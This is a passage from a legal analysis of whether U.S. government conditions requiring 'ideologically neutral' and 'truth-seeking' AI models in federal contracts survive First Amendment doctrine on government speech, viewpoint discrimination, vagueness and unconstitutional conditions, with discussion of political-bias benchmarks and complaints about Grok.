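The clinics also argued that the government was making them give up a constitutional right to get a grant. Rehnquist answered that the rules covered only the project, not the organisation that ran it. The organisation could still perform abortions and campaign for them, separately and with other money, and its staff could say what they liked when they weren't working for the project.

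In Rust v. Sullivan, Chief Justice Rehnquist recognised exceptions to the government's power to control the content of speech it funds. He named universities and places open to public debate, and left open whether conversations between doctors and patients might be another exception. In his view, the Title X regulations barely affected those conversations, because they didn't require a doctor to "represent as his own any opinion that he does not in ...". The program also offered no medical care after conception, so a patient would have no reason to take her doctor's silence about abortion as advice against it.

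Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent is more persuasive on this last point. He wrote that a woman at a Title X clinic has every reason to expect that her doctor won't withhold information relevant to her visit. He also objected that the Court had never before upheld the suppression of a viewpoint merely because the speaker had accepted public funds. He didn't believe that the department had simply confined the programme to preventing pregnancy, because the regulations let clinics screen for breast cancer and refer women to adoption services. Only two justices, Thurgood Marshall and John Paul Stevens, joined his First Amendment argument. Sandra Day O'Connor, the fourth dissenter, joined only the part in which he argued that the Court should have read the statute to avoid the constitutional question.

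### How *Rust* became a government speech case

Rehnquist's opinion was about funding and did not explicitly rely on the idea that the doctors were speaking for the government. The Court supplied that explanation four years later in *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia* (1995). The university used mandatory student fees to pay outside printers for student publications but refused to pay for a magazine with a Christian viewpoint. The Court found that the refusal violated the Free Speech Clause, as Nahmod Law's *Government Speech and Justice Souter (3)* (2010) recounts.

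Justice Anthony Kennedy had voted with Rehnquist in *Rust*, so he had to explain why the university couldn't choose what to fund the way the health department had. He answered that the department had hired private speakers to deliver its own message and could make sure they didn't garble it. The university had chosen to pay for a variety of private views rather than deliver a message of its own, so it couldn't leave out the religious ones.

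The Court applied this distinction to lawyers in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people in civil cases but barred them from arguing that an existing welfare law was invalid. Kennedy, again writing for five justices, held the restriction unconstitutional. He reasoned that a lawyer who sues a welfare office speaks for the client, and that the government has its own lawyers to speak for it. Congress, in his view, had distorted the way an existing medium of expression normally works. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the case was no different from *Rust*.

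An agency's chatbot could resemble either the Title X doctors or the lawyers in *Velazquez*. If it explains who qualifies for housing aid, it is delivering the agency's information, as the doctors were. If the agency also invites people to use the chatbot to write appeals against its decisions, the chatbot is helping them speak against the government. An instruction never to suggest that a regulation is invalid would be unobjectionable for the first use but close to the restriction in *Velazquez* for the second.

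### History, public perception and control

*Rust* and *Velazquez* involved professionals whom the government paid to talk to people. When a private party supplies an object or a design, courts use a three-factor test that comes from *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009). A park in the Utah city had 15 permanent displays, including a Ten Commandments monument, and private donors had given at least 11 of them. Summum, a religious organisation, sued when the city refused to let it add a monument to its own principles. The Supreme Court held that the monuments were the city's speech even though other people had designed and paid for them.

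In *Walker*, Breyer set out the reasons as three factors and applied them to licence plates. Texas drivers could pay extra for specialty plates, many of them proposed by private groups. A state board rejected a design with the Confederate battle flag because many people found it offensive.

The first factor is history, meaning whether governments have traditionally used this kind of expression to communicate. States had long put slogans on license plates to promote tourism and local industries. The second is public perception, meaning whom people would take to be speaking. People associate a Texas plate with the state because it has "TEXAS" across the top in large letters and works as a government ID. The third is control, which the board had because it gave final approval to every design. The Court ruled for Texas by five votes to four.

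In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called the plates "little mobile billboards" for the drivers' own messages, the ABA Journal reported. Texas had approved plates for Dr Pepper, golf enthusiasts and an estate agency, which makes it hard to believe that the state was speaking through all of them. Writing for the majority, Breyer held that the plates were government speech, but he accepted that drivers also convey the message on a plate, and that Texas couldn't make them display an ideological message they rejected.

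The Court has since refused to extend the doctrine much further. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the trademark office had refused to register the name of a rock band, The Slants, because it disparaged people of Asian descent. The government argued that registered trademarks were its own speech. Alito, this time writing for the Court, replied that if so, the government was "babbling prodigiously and incoherently", since the register contains millions of marks and many contradict each other. The office also didn't consider whether it agreed with a mark before registering it. Alito warned that if a seal of approval could turn private speech into government speech, the government could suppress opinions it disliked. He said that *Walker* was probably the doctrine's outer limit.

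*Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022) tested the control factor. Boston let private groups raise flags outside its city hall. It had approved about 50 different flags over twelve years and refused none until Harold Shurtleff applied to fly a Christian one. The Court used a "holistic inquiry" to decide whether the government meant to speak for itself or to regulate private expression. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, notes in its summary that the three factors aren't a mechanical test. Cities have traditionally used the flags outside their city halls to speak for themselves, but Boston had taken so little interest in what these flags looked like or meant that the Court found no government speech. Refusing Shurtleff's flag was therefore viewpoint discrimination.

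An agency that wants to claim a model's output as its own should use its right to approve that output. As Boston learned in *Shurtleff v. Boston*, a right of approval that nobody uses does little to show that the speech is the government's.

### The argument for neutrality conditions

From these cases a government lawyer could build the following defence:

1. The government may choose the viewpoint of its own speech.
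2. When an agency uses an LLM in its work, the model's output is the agency's speech.
3. The government may hire private parties to produce its speech and may tell them in the contract what it should say.
4. A neutrality condition controls only the output that the agency uses.

If all four premises hold, the condition doesn't restrict any private speech, and a court has no reason to apply strict scrutiny.

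Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published an early and careful version of this defence on the legal site Lawfare in August 2025. The article, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, called the order "likely constitutional". He explained why on a podcast that month, Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta's *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). He starts from the first premise and adds what he considers a corollary, that the government doesn't have to be neutral when it buys things for its own use. On this view it doesn't matter whether the agency adopts a model's answers as its own, because the agency is a customer and may decide which model is most useful to it.

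Rozenshtein relies mainly on *Rust*. He also stresses that the order applies only to the models the government buys, so a developer can sell "WokeGPT" to anyone. He accepts that contractors keep their First Amendment rights, and mentions two cases the government lost, the one about lawyers and *AOSI* (2013), which was about conditions on AIDS-prevention money. R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* reaches the same conclusion for a similar reason, that the order doesn't directly regulate how companies produce or use LLMs.

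Some critics called the order unconstitutional without addressing the government's role as a buyer. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* described the policy as "top-down censorship" that violates the First Amendment. Senator Ed Markey urged companies to fight the order as an "interference with private speech", according to *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*. Both assume that the speech is private, which Rozenshtein denies. A better reply would address each premise of his argument.

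The first premise is secure, but relying on it is awkward for this administration. The executive order calls for neutrality, while the government speech defence holds that the government may be as partisan as it likes. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in an article carried by Jewish World Review, said that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". Neither remark matters in court if the model's output is government speech, but if it isn't, Sacks's remark gives challengers useful evidence of viewpoint discrimination.

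Breyer justified leaving government speech alone on the ground that voters can punish officials for it. They can do that only if they know that officials chose the message, which is hard to recognise when the government describes a slant as neutrality. No court has required officials to disclose that they chose the message. But people who don't know that a message is official won't perceive the government as the speaker, which counts against the government under the second factor in *Walker*.

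*Rust* and *Rosenberger* support the third premise. An agency can tell an advertising firm what the agency's posters should say, and nothing in either decision suggests that the rules differ if the firm uses software. The contract can specify the work without requiring anyone to hold an opinion. Under *Rust*, the health department could tell doctors what to leave out while they were working at the project, but it did not tell medical schools what to teach them.

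That difference is a problem for the fourth premise, the weakest, because the executive order and the Department of Energy's clause can apply to how a developer builds its model as well as to the output the agency uses. A developer that satisfies these terms with a special system prompt for the agency has changed only what the agency receives, much as a Title X clinic ran a separate project. But if the developer has to retrain the model it sells to everyone, it has no separate project, and its other customers will get answers that the government shaped but never adopted as its own.

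Rozenshtein conceded that a challenger could bring a First Amendment claim if the purchases had large effects on what models tell the general public. He doubted that they would, partly because a developer can't easily steer a model while training it on an enormous body of text but can easily swap system prompts. He also thought the order made the neutrality principle much less burdensome by letting developers comply by disclosing the system prompt. His prediction was reasonable in August 2025 but is less so for the Department of Energy's clause, which has no such exception. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) predicted that the policy would affect the whole industry because the government buys so much.

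Rozenshtein's corollary about purchases also needs more support than he gives it. *Rust* concerned services that the government paid for so that patients would hear a particular message, whereas an agency that buys a research tool has no audience. The agency may well be free to choose the tool it prefers, but that freedom comes from being a buyer, and the government can't always punish its suppliers for their opinions. Under the *Rust* rules, providers could also still offer abortions through a separate operation, and Rehnquist relied heavily on that separation when he upheld the rules, but Rozenshtein describes them as limiting funds to providers that didn't offer abortions.

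### Choosing a model and choosing a library book

The second premise, that the output is the agency's speech, has a variation that does not depend on who wrote the text. The government might speak by selecting a model. The fullest judicial discussion of this idea is in the Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025).

Officials in Llano County, Texas, removed 17 books from the public library after complaints. Seven were humorous children's books with titles such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. Others dealt with sexuality, gender identity or the history of racism in the United States. Seven library patrons sued, and a district judge ordered the county to put the books back. The full appeals court reversed that order, and ten of the 17 judges held that the right to receive information doesn't allow a reader to challenge a library's choice of books.

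Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's opinion gave a second reason, that a library's choice of books is its own speech. Only seven of the 17 judges joined that part. Another seven dissented from the decision, and the other three supported only the first reason. Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies to Public Library Book* (2025), a law firm's note, follows Duncan's wording in calling the government speech conclusion a holding. The Volokh Conspiracy more accurately says that it isn't binding precedent, because it lacked a majority. The patrons asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing in *Little v. Llano Petition for Cert* (2025) that the ruling would "immunize flagrant viewpoint discrimination". The Court declined in December 2025, which leaves the government speech question open.

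Duncan compared the library to a museum, a newspaper and the editors of a poetry collection, which all express a judgment by selecting other people's work. He relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the decision developers cite to protect their own choices about content. The library's message, he wrote, is "These books are worth reading." On the first of the three factors, he noted that public libraries in the nineteenth century kept out most novels because they considered them bad for morals. On the second, he reasoned that a patron who can't find Stephen King's books on the shelves complains to the library board, not the author. On the third, he noted that librarians have always controlled their collections. The official Texas guide tells them to discard books with "biased, racist, or sexist" views.

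In 2024 the Eighth Circuit had rejected a similar argument about school libraries in Iowa. Borrowing the line from *Matal*, it said that a government speaking through all those books would be babbling. Duncan replied that his colleagues had misidentified the message. In his view, a library speaks through its selection of books, not through the words in them, so it doesn't endorse Hitler by stocking *Mein Kampf*.

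Duncan's argument is stronger on this point, but it gives an agency less than it needs. If choosing a model is like choosing a book, the agency says only that the model is worth using. What the model writes is still someone else's expression, or no one's. Duncan's reasoning would help an agency that compared three models and bought the one it considered least slanted. It gives much less support to a contract that orders the developer to alter the model, because the library in Llano only removed books and did not tell their authors to rewrite them.

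Duncan also thought the removals suppressed nobody's speech, since readers could buy the same books elsewhere or borrow them from a friend. The same would be true of a model if its developer kept selling the original version to everyone else.

### One model in four jobs

Whether a model's output is the agency's speech depends on how the agency uses the model. Courts consider the history of that kind of expression, whether the public is likely to think the government is speaking, and how much the government shaped the expression. All three can change without any change to the model's weights. For example, someone might ask whether systemic racism, one of the concepts listed in the executive order, helps explain why fewer black families own their homes. The model could give the same answer in four places, and the law could treat each answer differently.

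Suppose someone applying for housing aid asks a question of the chatbot on the department's website. Government offices have always answered the public's questions, whether by letter, at counters or on the telephone. The applicant sees the department's name and seal, and will probably take the reply as its position. The department's control over the message is less certain because no official reads the answers before they go out, but the same is true of a clerk on a telephone helpline, who plainly speaks for the office. If the department wrote the system prompt, supplied the official guidance, tested the chatbot and corrects its mistakes, it has done far more to shape the message than Boston did with its flags.

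This is the government's strongest case. The department could have the chatbot affirm that systemic racism matters, deny it, or say that it only helps with applications, which would resemble the limited service in *Rust*. A notice that the answers are computer-generated and don't represent the department's views would weaken its position. Llano County had a similar disclaimer about its books, which Duncan dismissed because the county's message lay in its choice of books, but a department that claims the answers themselves as its speech couldn't make that argument.

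**A drafting assistant.** An official at the same department asks the model to draft a speech on home ownership. Once the official approves the text and delivers it, it is the department's speech, just as it would be if a human speechwriter had written it. The official has no personal right to the speech, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that public employees don't speak as citizens when they carry out their duties. The department has the most control in this case because a person can reject or rewrite every sentence.

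Drafts that the official throws away are different, because the public never sees them and the department hasn't adopted them. The government can still tell a contractor what sort of draft it wants, as it can tell a speechwriter, so a condition on the assistant's output seems constitutionally safe. But the condition is less necessary, because the official can delete a sentence that takes the wrong side. A rule that reached the developer's training would be harder to justify as a way of controlling officials' speeches, since officials already control them.

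Suppose a department economist uses the model as a **research assistant**, asking the question to get an overview of the evidence. Nobody outside the department knows about the conversation. Agencies have long bought newspapers, databases and reference books, and no one supposes that the government asserts everything in them. If it did, it would constantly contradict itself, as it would if it endorsed every trademark it registers. The department may control the model's settings, but it hasn't presented the answer to anyone as its view.

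The second premise fails here because the government is receiving information rather than giving it out. The department doesn't have to buy a tool that its economists find unreliable or too opinionated. But if it refuses a model because of the developer's views on race, or makes the developer change them, it can't rely on the government speech doctrine and has to defend that decision as a purchase from a private speaker.

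**A tutor in a public school.** A pupil asks the question during a history lesson. States and school districts run most public schools, so a federal purchasing rule would directly affect only a few, such as those the Defense Department runs for military families. A state could write the same term into its own contracts. In *Chiras v. Miller* (2005), the Fifth Circuit held that when Texas chooses a textbook, "it is the state speaking, and not the textbook author". That reasoning applies well to an AI tutor that teaches the prescribed curriculum, because schools have always decided what to teach, parents know this, and officials can set the lesson.

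But a tutor does more than a textbook. When the pupil asks about something outside the course, the tutor is closer to the school library, on which the Eighth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. When the tutor helps with an essay arguing that systemic racism does or doesn't exist, the argument is the pupil's. A school can mark the essay for accuracy and style, but since *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the flag-salute case, it can't make a child profess a belief. A tutor that quietly turned every essay towards the school's opinion would come close to doing that, and the pupil would still have rights even if the tutor's output were called government speech.

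An agency could account for these differences in its contracts by applying the neutrality condition only to models that answer the public in its name, and by accepting a change of system prompt as compliance. All four premises would then have a good chance of being true. But the Department of Energy's clause applies the same standard of viewpoint balance to a tool that only employees use as to a public help page, so the department would need another justification for much of what the clause covers.

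## Whether "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" are neutral standards

When a department's economist uses a model to look up evidence, the department isn't speaking to anyone, so a neutrality condition on that model has to be judged as a rule about a private company's product. Whether the condition is constitutional then depends on whether it disfavours an opinion and whether a developer can tell how to comply.

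### Accuracy and the named concepts

Most of the truth-seeking principle would be ordinary in a contract for an encyclopedia. An agency that wants truthful answers about dates, statistics and the contents of a statute favours neither side, since left-wing and right-wing errors both breach the duty. "Analysis" and "objectivity" are harder to apply neutrally. An analysis of whether a tariff was wise has to weigh cheaper goods against lost jobs, and no factual record can show which weights are correct. The duty to admit uncertainty where "reliable information" conflicts also requires somebody to decide which information is reliable. If an official decides this in a dispute about the official's own claims, the principle could be used to insist on the government's answer. But these risks lie in how officials might apply the principle, and a court that looked only at its text would probably uphold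 it.

The neutrality principle begins with the even-handed phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but then refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI is the only dogma Trump named, and people use that word for beliefs they reject. The preamble to the White House order describes DEI as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that distort AI.

The order's definition of DEI covers distorted facts, but it also covers the "incorporation of concepts like" systemic racism, so an answer can fall under it merely for including an idea. Suppose an official asks why black families own fewer homes. One model gives discrimination by lenders as a main cause, and another attributes the gap to family structure and personal choices. Both answers favour one side of the same dispute, but only the first uses a concept on the list. Courts call it viewpoint discrimination when the government singles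 out one side of a dispute in this way.

Trump's examples are mixed too. Depicting a Viking as the wrong race is a factual error, and refusing to celebrate white people's achievements is unequal treatment, which a politically neutral rule would also prohibit. In the third example, a model maintained that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That answer is foolish but contains no factual error, so Trump was objecting to a moral judgment.

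The strongest textual support for the government's position is the last sentence of the principle, which forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" of any kind. A model built to flatter the president would break that rule. But because the rule covers only intentional encoding, a developer may break it by training away a slant its model absorbed from the internet, and does not break it by leaving the slant in place. The rule therefore wrongly treats unedited training data as the neutral starting point.

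### The objection and the defence

Senator Markey called the order unconstitutional and said it gives companies a financial reason to keep their chatbots from saying anything that would upset the administration. Samir Jain objected that the order excludes only left-leaning views. Trump's remarks at the signing support both objections. He said that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, Axios reported, and he encouraged "all American companies", not only federal suppliers, to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology".

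The defence of the order is that a buyer may prefer an accurate tool to an opinionated one, and that the condition governs only what a model adds without being asked, so opinions remain available to anyone who requests them. An official who needs the case for a diversity programme can ask for it, and the model may write it.

That defence is a good answer for users but only a partial one for developers. If a developer expresses anything through its model, it does so mainly through the defaults it trains, which the condition controls. The defence also works much better for some wordings than for others. A rule that a model shouldn't volunteer opinions on contested political questions restricts a subject, whichever side the model would have taken. The Department of Energy's clause comes close to such a rule. The executive order has the same rule in its last sentence, but the surrounding text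 describes which opinions the president had in mind.

### *NEA v. Finley*

The Supreme Court's nearest precedent on vague, value-laden criteria concerns grants from the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA), the federal agency that funds arts organisations. In 1989 members of Congress discovered that NEA money had helped support an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's homoerotic photographs and the work of Andres Serrano, who had photographed a crucifix in urine. Congress cut the agency's budget by $45,000, the exact amount that had gone to the exhibition and to Serrano. The next year it considered but rejected a ban on grants for work that denigrated a religion, a race or a sex. Instead, it told the NEA's chair to judge applications by artistic excellence and merit, taking into consideration "general standards of decency" and respect for the public's "diverse beliefs and values".

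Karen Finley and three other performance artists, whom the NEA had turned down, brought a facial challenge to the new words and won in two courts. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (O'Connor, 1998), with only Justice David Souter dissenting.

O'Connor's main reason was that the words imposed no requirement. They added "considerations" to a judgment the agency was already making, without barring any project or fixing how much decency should count. The artists had argued that hardly two people in the country could agree on what the public's values are. O'Connor reasoned that a standard with so little settled meaning therefore couldn't single out a particular view. Congress had also rejected a proposal to ban specific messages, which supported her reading. And the NEA had to reject most applicants on grounds of taste, so it couldn't be expected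 to be neutral in the way a university must be when it pays the printing bills of every eligible student paper.

She wrote that the Court would "confront a different case" if the NEA used its subjective criteria to impose "a penalty on disfavored viewpoints". Even when it gives subsidies, the government may not aim to suppress dangerous ideas. The Court also noted the NEA's concession that a more pressing question would arise if funding worked to drive certain viewpoints "from the marketplace".

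Justices on both sides of her thought this evasive. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that the clause plainly was viewpoint discrimination, because a disrespectful artist would always be at a disadvantage against a respectful one. A five-point handicap for black applicants to the civil service would be race discrimination, he pointed out, even if some still got jobs. He thought it also didn't matter that the terms were hard to define, because a preference for people with "Republican-party values" would be discriminatory however much people argued about what those values were. Souter agreed with all of that and thought the clause was void, but Scalia believed that declining to pay for speech doesn't abridge it, so the government may discriminate freely when it hands out money.

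Bloom (1999), in a law review article, called *Finley* "extraordinarily unsatisfying" as doctrine. That seems fair, since the decision rewards Congress for writing a rule too vague to enforce. But *Finley* is still the law, and under O'Connor's reasoning the executive order is harder to defend than the decency clause. The order makes compliance with its two principles a condition of eligibility, whereas the clause made decency one consideration among several. O'Connor was also reassured that Congress had declined to name a disfavoured ideology, and Trump chose to name one in the order.

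*Finley* supports the milder contract terms more strongly. GSA's final clause, which calls for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, is about as mild as the decency clause. The decision would also clearly allow an agency to score models on price, security, speed and the balance of their answers. But if the agency marked a model down for treating systemic racism as real, and never for treating it as a myth, that would be O'Connor's "different case".

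### The "gender ideology" review

A federal court has since heard such a case, again with the NEA as defendant. On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which bars federal money from promoting "gender ideology", defined to include the idea of "a vast spectrum of genders" disconnected from sex. The NEA first made grant applicants confirm that they understood the ban. Four arts organisations sued in March 2025, the agency withdrew the requirement, and at the end of April it announced a replacement modelled on what the Supreme Court had upheld in *Finley*. Expert panels would judge applications as before, and the chair alone would then consider, case by case, whether a project promoted gender ideology. The NEA wouldn't reject a project for that reason alone, but it admitted that the finding could count against a project and never in its favour.

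In *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts*, senior district judge William Smith struck the policy down on 19 September 2025 (Smith 2025). He first considered whose speech was at issue. The government argued that its decision to fund a work was its own speech, and the Llano County judges had heard a similar argument about choosing library books. Smith answered that the agency can endorse a project as good art without endorsing its message, and that the art was the artists' speech under all three of the factors courts usually apply.

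He then found that the policy restricted a viewpoint rather than a subject, because the NEA had not marked down every project about sex and gender, only those that promoted particular ideas about them, and "precisely because" they did. The factor's light weight did not make the policy constitutional. The government didn't try to satisfy strict scrutiny, and the only purpose it gave for the policy was to obey the president's order. Smith also found that the policy exceeded the chair's powers under the NEA's statute and that the agency had given no reasoned explanation for it.

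The NEA appealed on 17 November 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts*). The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard argument on 7 October 2026. Schrader (2026) reported in *Judges press NEA on 'gender ideology' grant penalty* that the government's lawyer, Jennifer Utrecht, conceded that the factor would always work as a penalty and that the government hadn't disputed that "viewpoint" was the best label for it. One judge quoted Scalia's five-point handicap to her. Another asked whether a president could have the NEA penalise applicants from ten groups that vote against him, and she said she didn't think the government would take that position.

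After these concessions, the appeals court will probably either decide whether the government may discriminate by viewpoint at all when it funds the arts, or rule on the NEA's statute alone and leave the constitutional question unresolved.

Utrecht's admission suggests that a practical test for AI contracts is to ask whether a standard that treats one opinion as a defect would also treat the opposite opinion as a defect. The NEA's policy would not. The Department of Energy's clause would, because a model would fail it by arguing either for or against diversity programmes by default. The executive order is unclear, because its general terms cover both kinds of model but its specific terms cover only one.

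The comparison is limited in ways that favour the government. Smith's finding that the art was private speech relied heavily on Congress having set up the NEA to encourage private expression, and no statute gives software purchasing that purpose. An agency also uses the software it buys, so it can argue, as the NEA couldn't, that slanted answers lead to bad memos. A court could fully accept Smith's account of viewpoint discrimination and still uphold a purchasing term on that ground, though it would be harder to explain why the reason applies to only one kind of slant.

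### Vagueness

A standard can also be too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. This happens if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it encourages officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, because breaking a criminal rule can lead to prison. They are stricter about rules that affect speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden will also avoid saying things that are allowed.

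The vagueness doctrine is weaker when the government funds speech than when it regulates it. In *Finley* the Supreme Court called the decency clause "undeniably opaque" and accepted that the same words might be too vague for a criminal statute. But when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign", a person who misreads the standard loses only a grant. The Court added that if the clause were too vague, every government scholarship for "excellence" would be too. Scalia thought the doctrine didn't apply to funding at all. Even Smith, who ruled against the NEA on nearly everything else, rejected the vagueness claim, partly because the artists had applied before the policy appeared and so couldn't have shaped their applications around its wording.

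An earlier NEA case supports the opposite conclusion. Before Congress adopted the decency clause, the agency made grantees certify in writing that they wouldn't spend its money on work it might consider obscene. In 1991 a federal court in California held that certification unconstitutionally vague, and the NEA didn't appeal. This is a single trial court's decision, but it makes sense to treat a vague promise more strictly than a vague selection criterion, because a grantee can breach the promise, while an applicant can submit the work and wait for a decision.

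A neutrality condition resembles the promise more than the criterion. A developer that misjudges it may have to repair the model at its own expense, go unpaid, enter its next bid with a bad performance record and pay to remove its product. A developer that wrongly assures the government of its compliance might also face a fraud claim, since Vought told agencies to mark the requirements as material to payment. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advised vendors to study the new clauses to reduce the risk of termination or "legal exposure". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators in September 2025 that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking were "pretty harsh".

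The government can reply that bidders may ask what a clause means before signing, that the order allows a reasonable time to correct problems, and that courts usually read an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. These protections are substantial, and vagueness alone probably won't defeat a neutrality condition. The vagueness argument is stronger as support for a viewpoint discrimination claim, because an official can use a word like "ideological" to penalise one side without saying so.

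### Measuring political bias

The vagueness problem would be smaller if neutrality could be measured. Developers and academics have tried to measure it, but their results depend heavily on what they count as neutral. Newer models have since replaced the ones scored below, but the differences between the methods remain.

OpenAI published a test in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased five ways, from a heated liberal version through a plain question to a heated conservative one. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

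- dismissing the user's view;
- inflaming it;
- stating a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing without good reason.

By this measure, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of bias. Heated liberal prompts biased the models' answers more than heated conservative ones did.

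Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, tested models with prompt pairs, a method that Vought's memo and the Department of Energy's clause also mention. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A tester might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and then one in favour of the Republicans', and a grading model would compare the two responses for depth and willingness. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

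Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments, and the ranking changed. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases, Grok 4 in 34%, Llama 4 in 31% and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, which put Sonnet slightly behind Llama after being far ahead of it on the first measure. Both companies used AI graders to assess their own products, so their rankings deserve some caution.

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw the lean. Respondents placed OpenAI's models furthest to the left, followed by xAI's. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people judged the answers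 less slanted.

*IssueBench* (2025), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests models on tasks closer to office work. It combines 212 political issues with thousands of templates taken from real requests, such as "write a blog about", and records which stance a model takes when the request does not ask for one. On a subset of the issues, every model tested was closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

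A company told to be neutral could aim for a model that helps both sides equally, doesn't state its own views, is seen by the public as fair, or takes positions midway between the two parties' voters. These aims conflict with each other, and some also conflict with the truth-seeking principle. An accurate model says no when asked whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Many Republicans would call that answer slanted, and a test that rewarded equally good essays for yes and no would reward the model for arguing something false. A developer can't score perfectly on both of the order's principles when the facts support one party's position.

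Vought's choice not to set a threshold looks sensible in this light, but it leaves developers unsure what they must do to comply. The Department of Energy's approved test suites take the opposite approach. If the department published them, developers would know what they had to pass, and the vagueness objection would be much weaker. The viewpoint question would then be about how the tests were written. Test writers have to decide which disputes have two respectable sides, and an official who pairs "vaccines are safe" with "vaccines are dangerous" has taken a position by treating this as one of them.

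### The complaint about Grok

A neutrally worded rule can still be biased in practice if officials enforce it against only one side. The best available test is how they treated a model accused of right-wing faults. In August 2025 a coalition asked Vought to keep Grok, xAI's model, out of federal agencies, arguing that it violated the "woke AI" order. Public Citizen (2025), the consumer group that published the letter, cited ideological bias, erratic behaviour and tolerance of hate speech. According to Axios' *civil rights groups urge gov to drop grok* (2025), more than 30 groups had joined, most of which opposed many of Trump's policies but were now invoking one of his own rules. A coalition member wrote in Lawfare that their examples included Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

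The following month GSA agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each, until March 2027. The coalition wrote again in October. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) somewhat overstated Kratsios's Senate testimony by treating it as an official admission that Grok broke the order. When Senator Jacky Rosen read him examples of antisemitic output, Kratsios agreed that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". But when Markey showed him a post in which Grok said it was trained to be a conservative alternative, he replied only that a model would violate the order "if" it wasn't truthful. He made no finding about the product GSA was selling, and a chatbot's description of its own training is poor evidence of how it was trained.

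The coalition sent Vought a third letter on 2 February 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children. Public Citizen complained in *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) that OMB still hadn't told agencies to stop using the model and that GSA still offered it. The coalition also asked again whether anyone had checked Grok against the two principles.

This proves less than the coalition believed, though it looks bad for the government. The order requires neutrality terms only in contracts made after OMB's guidance, and GSA announced its deal eleven weeks before that guidance. Agencies were to revise older contracts where practicable, and in February their deadline for new procedures was still five weeks away. Much of the complaint also concerned falsehood and sexual abuse, not ideology. Most importantly, the letters don't identify a left-leaning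 model that an agency rejected for comparable faults, and without one nobody can show that officials applied the rule to one side only. If an agency cancels a contract because a model leans left, the developer's lawyers will want to know what tests GSA ran on Grok.

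## Unconstitutional conditions: using a contract to reach speech outside it

A developer that objects to a neutrality condition can legally refuse to sell to the government and still sell the same model to banks and hospitals, so it isn't obvious that the condition takes anything away from the developer. Nobody has a right to a federal contract, and an agency that may decline to buy a model at all also seems free to buy it only on certain terms.

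The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions rejects that last step when the terms would require the seller to give up a constitutional right. If a city can't fine a newspaper for criticising the mayor, it shouldn't be able to suppress that criticism by threatening to place its public notices with a rival. But the doctrine can't forbid every term that affects speech, or a health department couldn't tell the firm that writes its leaflets what to put in them. The Supreme Court has been trying to separate the terms the doctrine forbids from those it allows for more than fifty years.

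### A teacher, a lobby group and the public broadcasters

Robert Sindermann taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before the state legislature. He also publicly backed a campaign to make Odessa a four-year college, a change the college's governing board opposed. In May 1969 the board let his contract lapse. It gave him no official reasons but issued a press release accusing him of insubordination.

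A trial judge dismissed Sindermann's claim because his contract had ended and the college had no tenure system. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he could bring a free speech claim even without a right to the job. The government may refuse a benefit for many reasons, but not because of a person's protected speech, since that would penalise the speech and achieve a result the government "could not command directly". The Court sent the case back because Sindermann still had to prove that his speech was the board's real reason for not renewing his contract.

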